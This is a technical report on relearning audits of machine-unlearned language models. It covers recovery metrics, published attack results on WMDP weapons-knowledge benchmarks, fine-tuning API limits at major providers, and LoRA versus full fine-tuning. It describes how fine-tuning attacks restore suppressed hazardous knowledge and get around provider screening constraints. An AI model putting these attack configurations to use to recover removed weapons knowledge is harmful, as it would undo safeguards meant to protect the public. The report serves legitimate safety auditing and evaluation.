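# Can Fine-Tuning API Access Replace Weight Access in Relearning Audits?

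## What a relearning audit measures and the two ways to run one

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The forget set is the data or knowledge the developer wants removed, such as one person's records, a copyrighted novel, or facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. Interest in these techniques grew out of privacy law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the EU's "right to be forgotten" raised the question of whether a company could remove one person's data from a model without paying to retrain it.

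Deleting a fact from a large language model is harder than deleting a record from a database, because the model spreads what it learned over billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and nobody can identify the ones that hold a given fact. Developers could train a new model without the unwanted data, but few will pay for that, so most unlearning methods adjust the existing weights. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removal and suppression. An adjustment might remove the data's influence from the weights, or it might only stop the model from producing the content.

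*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines a fact as removed when the weights after unlearning and the answer to a question about that fact share zero mutual information. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a developer had trained a model in that world and applied the same unlearning method to the date, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way from the weights in our world. A model that only declines to give the date, or gives a garbled one, does not meet this definition.

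Considerable evidence indicates that current unlearning methods mostly suppress knowledge rather than delete it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a model whose accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.90% to zero after unlearning. Prompt engineering, jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and quantization of the weights did not restore the knowledge, but further training brought accuracy back to 78.21%.

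*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 publicly released unlearned models, which had been trained on facts about fictitious authors and then trained to forget some of those authors. The researchers translated the models' intermediate computations into words and counted how often a forgotten author's name was among the ten likeliest, using only questions on which the model did not produce the name. In 85% of the models, the name appeared more often than in a reference model never trained on those authors, and in 73% the difference was statistically significant. Models with more of these traces also needed fewer steps of further training to recover the forgotten facts (rank correlation −0.70), but the traces barely predicted which facts would return.

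Such models still contain residual knowledge, knowledge that remains in the weights although the model no longer shows it when asked. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 passage by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in place. If unlearning adds only a wrapper, a little more training may remove it.

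### The audit, step by step

In a relearning attack, the attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on a little data to bring back knowledge that the data does not itself contain. An examiner running a relearning audit does the same thing to test a developer's claim that the knowledge is gone.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small, chosen dataset. The computer shows the model some text and calculates the loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. It then moves each parameter it may change slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Each round of changes is a step. The batch is the group of examples whose average loss decides the step, the learning rate sets how far the parameters move, and an epoch is one full pass through the data. With 628 training examples and a batch of four, an epoch takes 157 steps.

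Full fine-tuning may change every parameter of the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the model and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank.

The examiner first needs a test on the subject the model was meant to forget. Much of the literature uses the one that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which has 4,157 four-option questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, written to approximate dangerous knowledge without disclosing it. A model that guesses scores about 25% on the biology part, WMDP-Bio. The examiner records the original model's score, if the developer will supply it, and then scores the unlearned model.

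The auditor then fine-tunes the model. If the training examples contain the answers to the test, a higher score afterwards may show only that the model has learned the facts afresh. Deeb and Roger avoid this by collecting facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They split each collection into five parts of 157 questions, train on four and test on the fifth. The unlearning covered all five parts, so if training on four raises the score on the fifth, the improvement most likely comes from knowledge still in the weights. Some published tests are looser. *BLADE* (2026) fine-tunes on the forget set itself, for one epoch at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. This is a fair check of how quickly a model picks the material up again, but it cannot distinguish recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge.

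A control run can show how much the training data itself leaks. Deeb and Roger gave the same treatment to a model that had never seen their invented birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, so the training data leaked little. Song and colleagues ran the same attack on a reference model that had never been trained on the target data, and counted only the recovery beyond what that model reached.

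Finally the examiner scores the fine-tuned model on the held-out questions and compares. The recovery fraction is the share of the performance lost in unlearning that fine-tuning brings back:

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{score after relearning} - \text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after unlearning}}$$

Suppose a model scores 65% on a four-option biology test. Unlearning lowers its score to 30%, and fine-tuning on related material raises it to 58%. The fraction of lost accuracy recovered is (58 − 30) / (65 − 30), or 0.80. A value of 0 would mean that fine-tuning recovered none of the loss, and 1 would mean that it recovered all of it.

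Papers use several other measures with similar names that are easy to confuse. The difference between the two later scores (28 points in the example) is common, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that it is hard to interpret when models start from different scores. Deeb and Roger divide the relearned model's score by the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. Their headline result, that fine-tuning recovers at least 88% of the original accuracy for knowledge from pretraining, uses this measure, which is not zero when nothing is recovered. If the invented model had stayed at 30% and the original at 65%, their rate would still be 46%. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count the share of successfully unlearned questions that an attack makes the model answer again. The "recovery rate" in *Layered Unlearning for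 Adversarial Relearning* (2025) compares the gains of two unlearned models and treats any score below 25% after unlearning as 25% so that a model below chance does not inflate the figure.

The fraction is unreliable if unlearning removed only a few points, because the denominator is then tiny and noise can change the result substantially. Noise matters even with a larger denominator. Deeb and Roger put the margin of error on their scores at up to 5.5 points, which would move the fraction by about 0.16 in the invented example. A low fraction can also come from a broken model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) warns that a model whose general abilities collapsed during unlearning may look resistant to attack.

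Results from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, show the problem. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that scored 0.70 on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. They then ran six attacks that alter the model's weights or activations, including three forms of fine-tuning. For four of the unlearning methods, the table gives the recovery fraction under the most successful attack. Fluency is the model's score on a test of long written answers, on which the original model scored 0.78.

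| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | After the best attack | Recovery fraction | Fluency after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Only TAR appeared to resist relearning, but its fluency score of 0.12 means the model is barely usable, which may partly explain the low recovery. GradDiff damaged fluency nearly as much and the knowledge still came back, so low fluency doesn't guarantee resistance. An audit that reports a recovery fraction should also report a general-ability score.

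*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the whole procedure. It argues that fine-tuning in effect produces a new model, whose answers are no evidence about the one the developer unlearned, and proposes testing with prompts only. The control runs answer part of this objection, since a model that never held the facts does not produce them after the same training. The rest depends on whether people outside the company will ever be able to train the model. If they won't, its behavior under prompting is most of what matters, but if they will, they will end up using the "new model", so its answers matter too.

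### Two routes and two kinds of release

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) revived unlearned knowledge with harmless public text. They distinguish two types of attacker by what each can access, and the same distinction applies to auditors.

With weight access, the auditor holds the model's parameters and can apply any training method to them. The alternative is a hosted fine-tuning service, where the provider trains a copy of its model on the customer's data and keeps the weights on its own servers. The customer uses an API to request the training and query the tuned model. Hu and colleagues note that an attacker may also use such a service for some public models, because a model may be too large for the attacker's own machines.

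How much the choice of route matters depends on how the developer releases the model. In the first case, the model stays closed and outsiders can fine-tune it only through the service. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as a safeguard for this case. The provider removes hazardous knowledge before serving the model, so that neither trick prompts nor harmful fine-tuning jobs can recover it. An auditor who uses the service has roughly the attacker's tools. The provider can also withdraw or patch the model later, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that, for its own method, a developer can reapply the unlearning update after a customer's fine-tuning and largely restore the effect.

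In the second situation the weights are public or soon will be. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can then switch off any filter outside the model, change the weights however they like, and pass on copies that no one can recall. An audit through a fine-tuning service is then a substitute for a stronger audit. It may still make sense, because a developer can offer the service as a trial before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues mention this option and add that the developer would typically not want to restrict the training data, since the trial is meant to reveal realistic misuse. Theft can also move a model from the first situation to the second, and Che and colleagues count leaked models among those for which attacks on the weights matter.

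### The question, stated formally

An attack configuration is one choice of adapter (LoRA at some rank, or none), data, loss, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Each of these can change the outcome. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few examples from the forget set or close to it fully restored the knowledge, but fine-tuning on unrelated examples did not. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured the result after each of six epochs and kept the best. They found that the result also depended on which part of the question and answer the loss covered.

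What an audit wants to know is the worst case, so it reports the highest recovery over the configurations it may try. Write *R(a)* for the recovery fraction that configuration *a* produces, *W* for the set of configurations open to someone who holds the weights, and *S* for those that the service accepts. Anything the service can do to its copy of the model, a weight holder could do as well, provided both are training the same model, so *S* is a subset of *W*. The maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole:

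$$\max_{a \in S} R(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in W} R(a)$$

A real audit falls short of even the left-hand side, because it tries only a finite list of attacks. Che and colleagues likewise point out that the worst behaviour found by prompt-based testing is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. Weight access does not remove this limit. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that established fine-tuning attacks did not bring back the forgotten classes. The study then designed a new attack around a weakness the old ones had missed, on the ground that their failure "does not imply safety".

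The service adds a second shortfall, the difference between the two maxima. The inequality gives its sign but not its size. Suppose a weight holder can reach a recovery fraction of at most 0.80 on some model. If the service's maximum is 0.75, the auditor loses very little by not having the weights. But the service's maximum might be only 0.10 if the only configurations that work need a loss function or learning rate it does not offer, and the developer would then publish a model that looks clean but isn't. This second outcome would violate a rule that Che and colleagues borrow from safety engineering, that a system should be tested under stresses at least as great as those it will meet in use.

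The size of the gap is therefore an empirical question that depends on whether an attacker needs the configurations that a service rules out. There is no general answer yet. Casper and colleagues write that trying every configuration would take too much computing, that safeguards which hold against some forms of tampering fail against others, and that researchers do not yet know which configurations a stress test needs and which are redundant.

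## What hosted fine-tuning services let a customer change

How much an auditor loses by using a hosted service instead of the weights depends on which attack configurations the service accepts, and providers document much of this. Hosted services come in two types. A managed fine-tuning API takes a data file and a few settings, runs the provider's training program, which the customer never sees, and returns a model to query. With a low-level training API, the customer writes the training loop and loss function, and the provider's computers run the computations on base weights that the customer never holds.

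### A job on a managed API

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a complete job. The customer writes a text file with at least ten examples, one per line, each pairing a user's message with the reply the model should give. The customer uploads the file, then sends a request with the file's ID, the base model and the training method. OpenAI's sample job runs for ten epochs with a batch size of one and finishes about 15 minutes after the request. The service then returns the name of a new model, which the customer uses in ordinary queries in place of the base model's name.

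A relearning audit fits this procedure fairly easily. An auditor could write Deeb and Roger's 628 training facts as questions and answers, upload them, ask for six epochs with a batch size of four (942 steps), and test the tuned model on the 157 held-out questions. OpenAI's API reference, *Create fine-tuning job*, lists a range of 1 to 50 epochs and batch sizes of 1 to 256 as of 9 November 2026. The cap on training length hardly restricts a small relearning attack. The same 628 facts would give 31,400 steps with 50 epochs and a batch size of one, and an auditor could train for longer by starting a new job from the tuned model, which OpenAI allows.

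The learning rate is harder to set exactly, because the customer chooses only a multiplier, which can be any number above zero, and the reference does not give the base rate. An auditor can still try several multipliers and keep the best result, but nobody outside OpenAI can use the service to repeat *BLADE*'s attack at exactly 2×10⁻⁵ or tell how close a given multiplier comes to that rate.

Deeb and Roger scored the model after every epoch. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each epoch but keeps only the last three, so an auditor who wants scores for all six epochs needs to run one job of three epochs and another of six. OpenAI's job request also has no setting for which part of the question and answer the loss covers. The auditor can partly work around this by moving the question into the reply, so that the loss covers both.

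OpenAI offers three training objectives. Supervised tuning raises the probability of the replies in the file. Preference tuning, which uses a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), takes a prompt *x* with a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

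Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model before training, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The customer can't change the formula but can set β to any value above 0 and up to 2. A higher value keeps the model closer to its starting point. In an audit the starting point is the unlearned model, so an auditor looking for hidden knowledge would want a low β.

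The third objective is reinforcement tuning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader supplied by the customer scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that this cannot work on a task where the model never succeeds, and that tasks should be hard to guess. Four-option questions are a poor fit because an unlearned model gets about a quarter of them right by luck, and the grader would reward those guesses as if the model knew the answers. Open-ended questions would avoid this problem, but a model whose knowledge is thoroughly suppressed might never answer one correctly, which would leave nothing to reinforce.

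### A job on a low-level API

With a low-level API, the auditor's own program controls the training loop. At each step, the program picks a batch and sends it to the service, which computes the loss and gradient. The program then requests a parameter update at a learning rate the auditor chooses.

An auditor repeating the same experiment this way could have the program count every word of the question and the answer toward the loss for the first 300 steps and only the answer afterwards. The program could also test the model on the held-out questions every 20 steps, halve the learning rate whenever the score drops, and stop when the score has been flat for a while. It could add a loss term that penalizes the model for changing its answers on unrelated subjects. On a managed API, the auditor could imitate part of this by mixing ordinary text into the data file, but could not change the loss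 or the learning rate while the job runs.

Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and tunes models, has removed its managed reinforcement learning service and now directs customers to its Training API. The API's examples include GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with the customer's own code for generating the model's attempts. An older Fireworks AI parameter reference limited the managed service to LoRA ranks from 4 to 128, one to ten epochs, and learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁴. *BLADE*'s learning rate falls within that range. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, launched Tinker, another low-level service, in October 2025. At launch, it trained LoRA adapters on open-weight models.

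Even with a low-level API, an auditor can do only what the service's functions allow and cannot edit the parameters directly, for example by deleting some of them or adding random noise before training starts.

### How the managed services compare

Google Cloud tunes its Gemini models on the platform formerly called Vertex AI. As of 24 November 2026, it offers supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning. Customers can also resume training from an earlier tuned model and apply reinforcement tuning on top of supervised tuning. Reinforcement jobs can combine up to 16 reward functions, including the customer's own Python code. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three main settings for supervised jobs: the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier. Google recommends leaving all three at their defaults for the first job because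 those values gave the best output quality in its benchmarking. An auditor is instead trying to recover removed knowledge, so a default run that recovers nothing is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

According to an older guide, Google Cloud in December 2025 allowed adapter sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and up to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training file could hold a gigabyte, or ten million text examples, far more than any relearning attack needs. Google guaranteed each project only one tuning job at a time unless the customer asked for more. Trying six learning rates at each of Flash's five adapter sizes would take 30 jobs, run one after another on the minimum quota.

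Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* (as of 25 November 2026) describes a separate service for open models. Unlike the Gemini service, which withholds the weights, this service writes the finished model's weights to the customer's own storage. The customer can also start from their own checkpoint if its architecture matches that of a supported model. An examiner could therefore upload a published unlearned model and attack it there, but only after obtaining its weights.

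Of the 24 open models on Google's list, nine accept only LoRA, ten accept only full fine-tuning, and five accept both. The LoRA-only group includes all four Gemma 4 models, Qwen 3.8 27B and Llama 4 Scout. An examiner can run the same data through both modes on the five models that accept both, which include Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B.

Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and says in its guide, as of December 2025, that it fine-tunes with LoRA. The job request in Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* follows OpenAI's, including the names of the settings. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service pauses a reinforcement job once training and grading have cost $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further cap.

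| Service | Models | Adapter | Settings and ranges | Other caps | Objectives | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family; o4-mini for reinforcement | No setting; type not given | Epochs 1–50; batch 1–256; learning-rate multiplier above 0; DPO β above 0, up to 2 | At least 10 examples (supervised); at most 50,000 (reinforcement) | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | A model name to query |
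| Google Cloud, Gemini | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Sizes 1–16 (2.5 Flash) or 1–8 (2.5 Pro) | Epochs; adapter size; learning-rate multiplier | 1 GB or 10 million text examples (2.5 models) | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | An endpoint to query |
| Google Cloud, open models | 24 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and GLM families | LoRA, full fine-tuning or both, by model | Tuning mode; epochs | 2,048 to 12,288 tokens per example | Supervised; distillation for eight models | Weight files |
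| Microsoft | OpenAI models, including o4-mini | LoRA | As in OpenAI's request | Pause at $5,000 (reinforcement) | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | A model to deploy on Azure |

Google caps the length of examples in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers.

### What the documentation leaves out

OpenAI's settings for supervised and preference fine-tuning include neither an adapter type nor a rank, and OpenAI does not say in its supervised fine-tuning guide whether it uses LoRA or changes every parameter. Microsoft uses LoRA to fine-tune OpenAI's models, so it is reasonable to guess that OpenAI does too, but the two companies run separate services and may use different methods.

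If an OpenAI fine-tuning job recovers nothing from an unlearned model, the auditor can't tell how thorough the test was. OpenAI may have trained every parameter, which is close to an attacker's strongest ordinary method, or only a rank-4 adapter, which is much narrower. Repeating the job on an open model wouldn't settle the question, because the auditor has no way to know which adapter to copy.

Google discloses more but still leaves gaps. According to its guide to tuning Gemini, a supervised job learns additional parameters and combines them with the original model, which rules out full fine-tuning. Google names LoRA as the method for reinforcement tuning. For supervised tuning, it offers an "adapter size" of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, which it describes only as influencing the number of trainable parameters. These values are probably LoRA ranks. Google doesn't say which of the model's layers have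 adapters, and an adapter that covers every layer can have much more capacity than one of the same rank that covers only a few.

Neither company's job guide names the optimizer, the rule that turns the direction of improvement into a change in the parameters. Neither describes how the learning rate varies during a job, so the fourth epoch of a six-epoch job may not match the fourth epoch of a four-epoch job. OpenAI's settings default to "auto", which lets the service choose the values. The sample job record lists the number of epochs, the batch size and the multiplier, so an auditor can at least report those.

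### Screening of data and finished models

OpenAI automatically screens the training and test files when a reinforcement fine-tuning job begins. It also tests the finished model in 13 safety categories, such as harassment, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts. If too many responses in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model's deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. A customer who pauses a job gets a snapshot of the model, which must pass the same safety tests before use.

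None of the 13 categories is specific to biological or chemical weapons, though the category for illicit acts could cover some of that material. Google's guides to tuning Gemini and open models describe no comparable screening, but Google may still do some. An audit that needs hazardous training text could fail at either of OpenAI's checks, and if the second one blocks the model, the auditor cannot score it.

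### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as of 3 August 2026, gives three dates:

- From 7 May 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer create one.
- From 2 July 2026, OpenAI also shut out organizations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The wording leaves it unclear whether the 60 days run back from 2 July or from the date of each new request.
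- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to create new jobs.

In the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer quoted an email that gives the same final date. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI's API reference still documented the request that creates a fine-tuning job, which is consistent with this schedule.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is already mostly closed to outside auditors. An organization that had not fine-tuned an OpenAI model before May 2026 cannot start now, and one that had can continue only if it has kept using a tuned model. OpenAI's notice covers its "self-serve" platform, so the company could still arrange jobs for a chosen partner.

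OpenAI also scheduled o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and their fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October 2026. If the company kept to that schedule, its own platform has had no model for reinforcement tuning since then, because o4-mini was the only one it offered. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had no shutdown date as of August.

Existing tuned models will answer queries until OpenAI retires the base model underneath. After that, nobody can query the tuned model to recheck an audit result, and the auditor has no weights to share with someone who doubts the finding. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster timeline. It also says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running longer.

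### Which frontier models outsiders can tune

Outsiders cannot fine-tune any current OpenAI flagship model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, all from April 2025, while the replacements OpenAI now recommends for its retired models are mostly from the GPT-5.6 series.

Google lets customers tune models closer to the frontier. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google made supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, along with continued tuning and saved checkpoints. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and the same notes already cover a newer generation, Gemini 4 Neon. Which open models customers can tune depends on size. Google's service tunes GLM 4.7 Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, but offers the newer GLM 5.2 only as a teacher whose answers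 train smaller models. Anyone with enough computing power can tune an open model without a service.

A relearning audit also requires the provider to offer fine-tuning on the unlearned model itself. A result on GPT-4.1 is weak evidence of what a later, unlearned model retains.

### What each type of service rules out

The ordinary relearning configurations are the ones an attacker with the weights would try first. They use full fine-tuning or LoRA at various ranks, with several learning rates and a few hundred to a few thousand steps. The training data is the forget set or related text, and the loss covers either the answer alone or the whole passage.

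- A managed API for a closed model leaves room for a few thousand steps and a range of relative learning rates. On Gemini it rules out full fine-tuning and, by the published limits for the 2.5 models, adapter sizes above 16. Microsoft's use of LoRA rules out full fine-tuning there too, and on OpenAI's platform the customer cannot tell. All three services fix the supervised loss, so an auditor can change what it covers only by rearranging the data. OpenAI's screening may also rule out training on the forget set if the removed knowledge is hazardous.
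- Google's managed service for open models rules out full fine-tuning on nine of its 24 models and LoRA on ten others, and it offers no custom loss. These limits don't bind an examiner for long, because the service returns the weights, and the examiner can continue the attack elsewhere with any method.
- A low-level training API rules out very little in the loss, the learning rate, the number of steps or the timing of the tests. The main restriction is the adapter. If the service trains only LoRA adapters, as Tinker did at launch, full fine-tuning is unavailable, and the highest rank the service accepts limits how much of the model the attack can change.

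## Experiments comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

Some hosted services train only LoRA adapters, while an attacker who has the weights can use LoRA or full fine-tuning, whichever works better. The restriction to LoRA therefore weakens an audit only if full fine-tuning recovers knowledge that LoRA does not.

### How LoRA changes a model

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that multiply a layer's input to produce its output. LoRA leaves such a matrix, *W*, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

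$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *r* is the rank and α is a constant that scales the change. If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, *A* is *r* × 4,096 and *B* is 4,096 × *r*. *W* then has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

Each layer of Llama-3-8B has seven such matrices of various sizes. Four are in the attention part, which combines information from different words, and three are in the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Together, the seven matrices contain about 218 million numbers, and rank-16 adapters on all of them contain about 1.3 million.

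The rank also limits what changes an adapter can make. A rank-1 adapter can detect one pattern in a layer's input and add one fixed pattern to the output, scaled by how strongly the input matches. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen such pairs of patterns.

Whether such a narrow change can undo unlearning depends on what the unlearning did. If it added much the same disturbance for every hazardous question, an adapter needs only a few patterns to detect hazardous text and subtract the disturbance. Some unlearning methods use LoRA themselves. Che and colleagues used a rank-16 adapter for Representation Rerouting, which trains the model to send hazardous topics to unrelated internal states. An attacker's rank-16 adapter on the same matrices could in principle learn the exact opposite of that update and cancel it, but training may not find this solution.

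LoRA could also fail because unlearning by full fine-tuning may spread its changes over more directions than a small adapter can reach. Or the unlearning may have destroyed the facts, in which case training has to teach the model each one again, and a small adapter may not have enough capacity.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* provides some evidence that the changes are concentrated. The study split the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the model's activity varies along them. With full fine-tuning, the few dominant components accounted for most of the change caused by unlearning and also recovered most during relearning. The pattern was the same with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64 for four unlearning methods. This analysis shows where recovery happens inside the model, but it doesn't measure how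 many test questions the model gets right again.

### Eight unlearning methods under both kinds of attack

In a 2025 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Che and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on 64 unlearned models. They saved eight versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct during each of their eight unlearning runs, which makes 65 models with the original.

They attacked these models in eleven ways. Five used only the prompt. Three were automated searches for text that triggers the right answer, one had a second model write and revise the prompt, and one was a hand-written introduction that presented the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key. The other six changed the model itself. Two disturbed its internal activations, one deleted the 15% of weights that mattered least, and three were fine-tuning: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and "benign" LoRA on ordinary Wikipedia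 text. Both LoRA attacks used rank 16.

Tampering recovered much more than prompting did against RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text. The best prompt attack raised the unlearned model's WMDP-Bio score from 0.26 to 0.34, a recovery fraction of (0.34 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26), or 18%, compared with 70% for the best tampering attack. Fine-tuning also took less computation, with at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes by the paper's count, while GCG, the best-known automated prompt search, took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes.

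The fine-tuning attacks had these settings:

| Attack | Training text | Examples | Batch size | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-1 | Hazardous biology | 400 | 16 | 2×10⁻⁵ | 25 |
| Full-2 | Hazardous biology | 64 | 8 | 2×10⁻⁵ | 16 |
| Full-3 | Harmless biology | 64 | 64 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| Full-4 | Harmless biology | 64 | 64 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| LoRA-1 | Hazardous biology | 400 | 8 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 50 |
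| LoRA-2 | Harmless biology | 400 | 8 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 50 |
| LoRA-3 | Hazardous biology | 64 | 8 | 1×10⁻⁴ | 16 |
| LoRA-4 | Harmless biology | 64 | 8 | 1×10⁻⁴ | 16 |
| Benign-1 | Wikipedia text | 400 | 8 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 50 |

These settings don't quite match the paper's text, which gives a maximum of 16 steps and 128 examples. The 25 steps listed for Full-1 also seem to cover only one of its two epochs.

Full-4, the smallest attack, took a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology and raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Every method that left the model usable lost more than 30 points of its protection to at least one fine-tuning attack. TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attackers, held up better but left the model barely usable. Only one of the nine attacks raised TAR's score by more than ten points, although the largest gain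 in the paper's summary of scores is eight.

When Che and colleagues grouped attacks by which models they succeeded on, LoRA and full fine-tuning resembled each other less than prompt attacks resembled attacks on the activations. The full fine-tuning attacks also differed a good deal from one another. The paper's main claim for fine-tuning as a conservative test is based on the better of a LoRA attack and a full attack, which did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Against a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers could not see, the figure was 60 of 65. An auditor who has only LoRA cannot assume that the same assurance holds.

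It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the adapter, because most of these attacks differ in several settings at once. The closest pair, Full-2 and LoRA-3, use the same data, batch size and number of steps, but LoRA-3's learning rate is five times as high. Even that may be too low, since other experiments suggest that LoRA needs a rate ten to fifteen times that of full fine-tuning. A higher rate might therefore have made the LoRA attacks stronger.

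### Other tests on unlearned models

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) directly compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for relearning, using models that had been unlearned with three methods, each of which could change every parameter. LoRA recovered the forgotten content faster and more completely. The paper's explanation is that confining the update to a few low-rank parameters lets the model recover with very little training.

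Another possible explanation is that a relearning attack has to remove the suppression without damaging the knowledge underneath, and LoRA may do less damage. Two general studies from 2024 found that LoRA disturbs a model's earlier abilities less than full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a model trained on 20 billion tokens of code scored 0.545 on a measure of retained general ability after full fine-tuning and 0.617 after rank-256 LoRA. After instruction training on code, the scores were 0.414 for full fine-tuning and 0.509 for rank-64 LoRA. For mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.613 for full fine-tuning and 0.616 for rank-256 LoRA.

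LoRA's lower forgetting could have meant only that it had learned less of the new material. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well and found that LoRA still forgot less. At large learning rates, however, LoRA sometimes forgot more than full fine-tuning, so an auditor who raises the rate to strengthen LoRA's effect may lose this advantage. Lower forgetting could also be a drawback, because the suppression is itself something the model learned earlier, and a method that forgets less might leave more of it in place. The result from *Rethinking Benign Relearning* counts against that worry for the three methods it tested, but three methods are too few to generalize to all of them.

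*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) tested whether margin calibration, a defence that works against LoRA, also works against stronger attacks. Margin calibration is a finishing step for models that another method has already unlearned. The study applied five unlearning methods to a one-billion-parameter model and attacked each resulting model with and without calibration. The standard attack was LoRA at rank 8, and the stronger ones included LoRA at rank 32 and full fine-tuning. For all five methods, the calibrated model leaked less than the uncalibrated one under every stronger attack. The full fine-tuning run also had a larger training budget, which made the test harder still.

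This result is encouraging for an auditor who wants to rank several unlearned models, since a LoRA test would have picked the same winner. It's less useful for measuring how much knowledge one model still holds. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* explicitly limits its claim to the order of the models at a fixed attack strength, which is a rank-16 adapter trained on 50 documents for five epochs. The adapters also sit on the same matrices that the unlearning changed, an advantage that an outside auditor may lack. The learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is at the low end of what researchers normally use and is probably very low for LoRA.

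### Defences that stop only some kinds of training

A model trained to resist a particular set of attacks may not resist others. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains models in this way, and tested it with 26 simulated attackers in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity. The attackers varied in optimizer, learning rate, number of steps, data and type of fine-tuning, and trained for 500 steps by default. TAR withstood many of them, but its resistance was uneven against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA, and against some learning rates unlike those used in its training. The paper attributes this to TAR's sensitivity to the attackers sampled during training.

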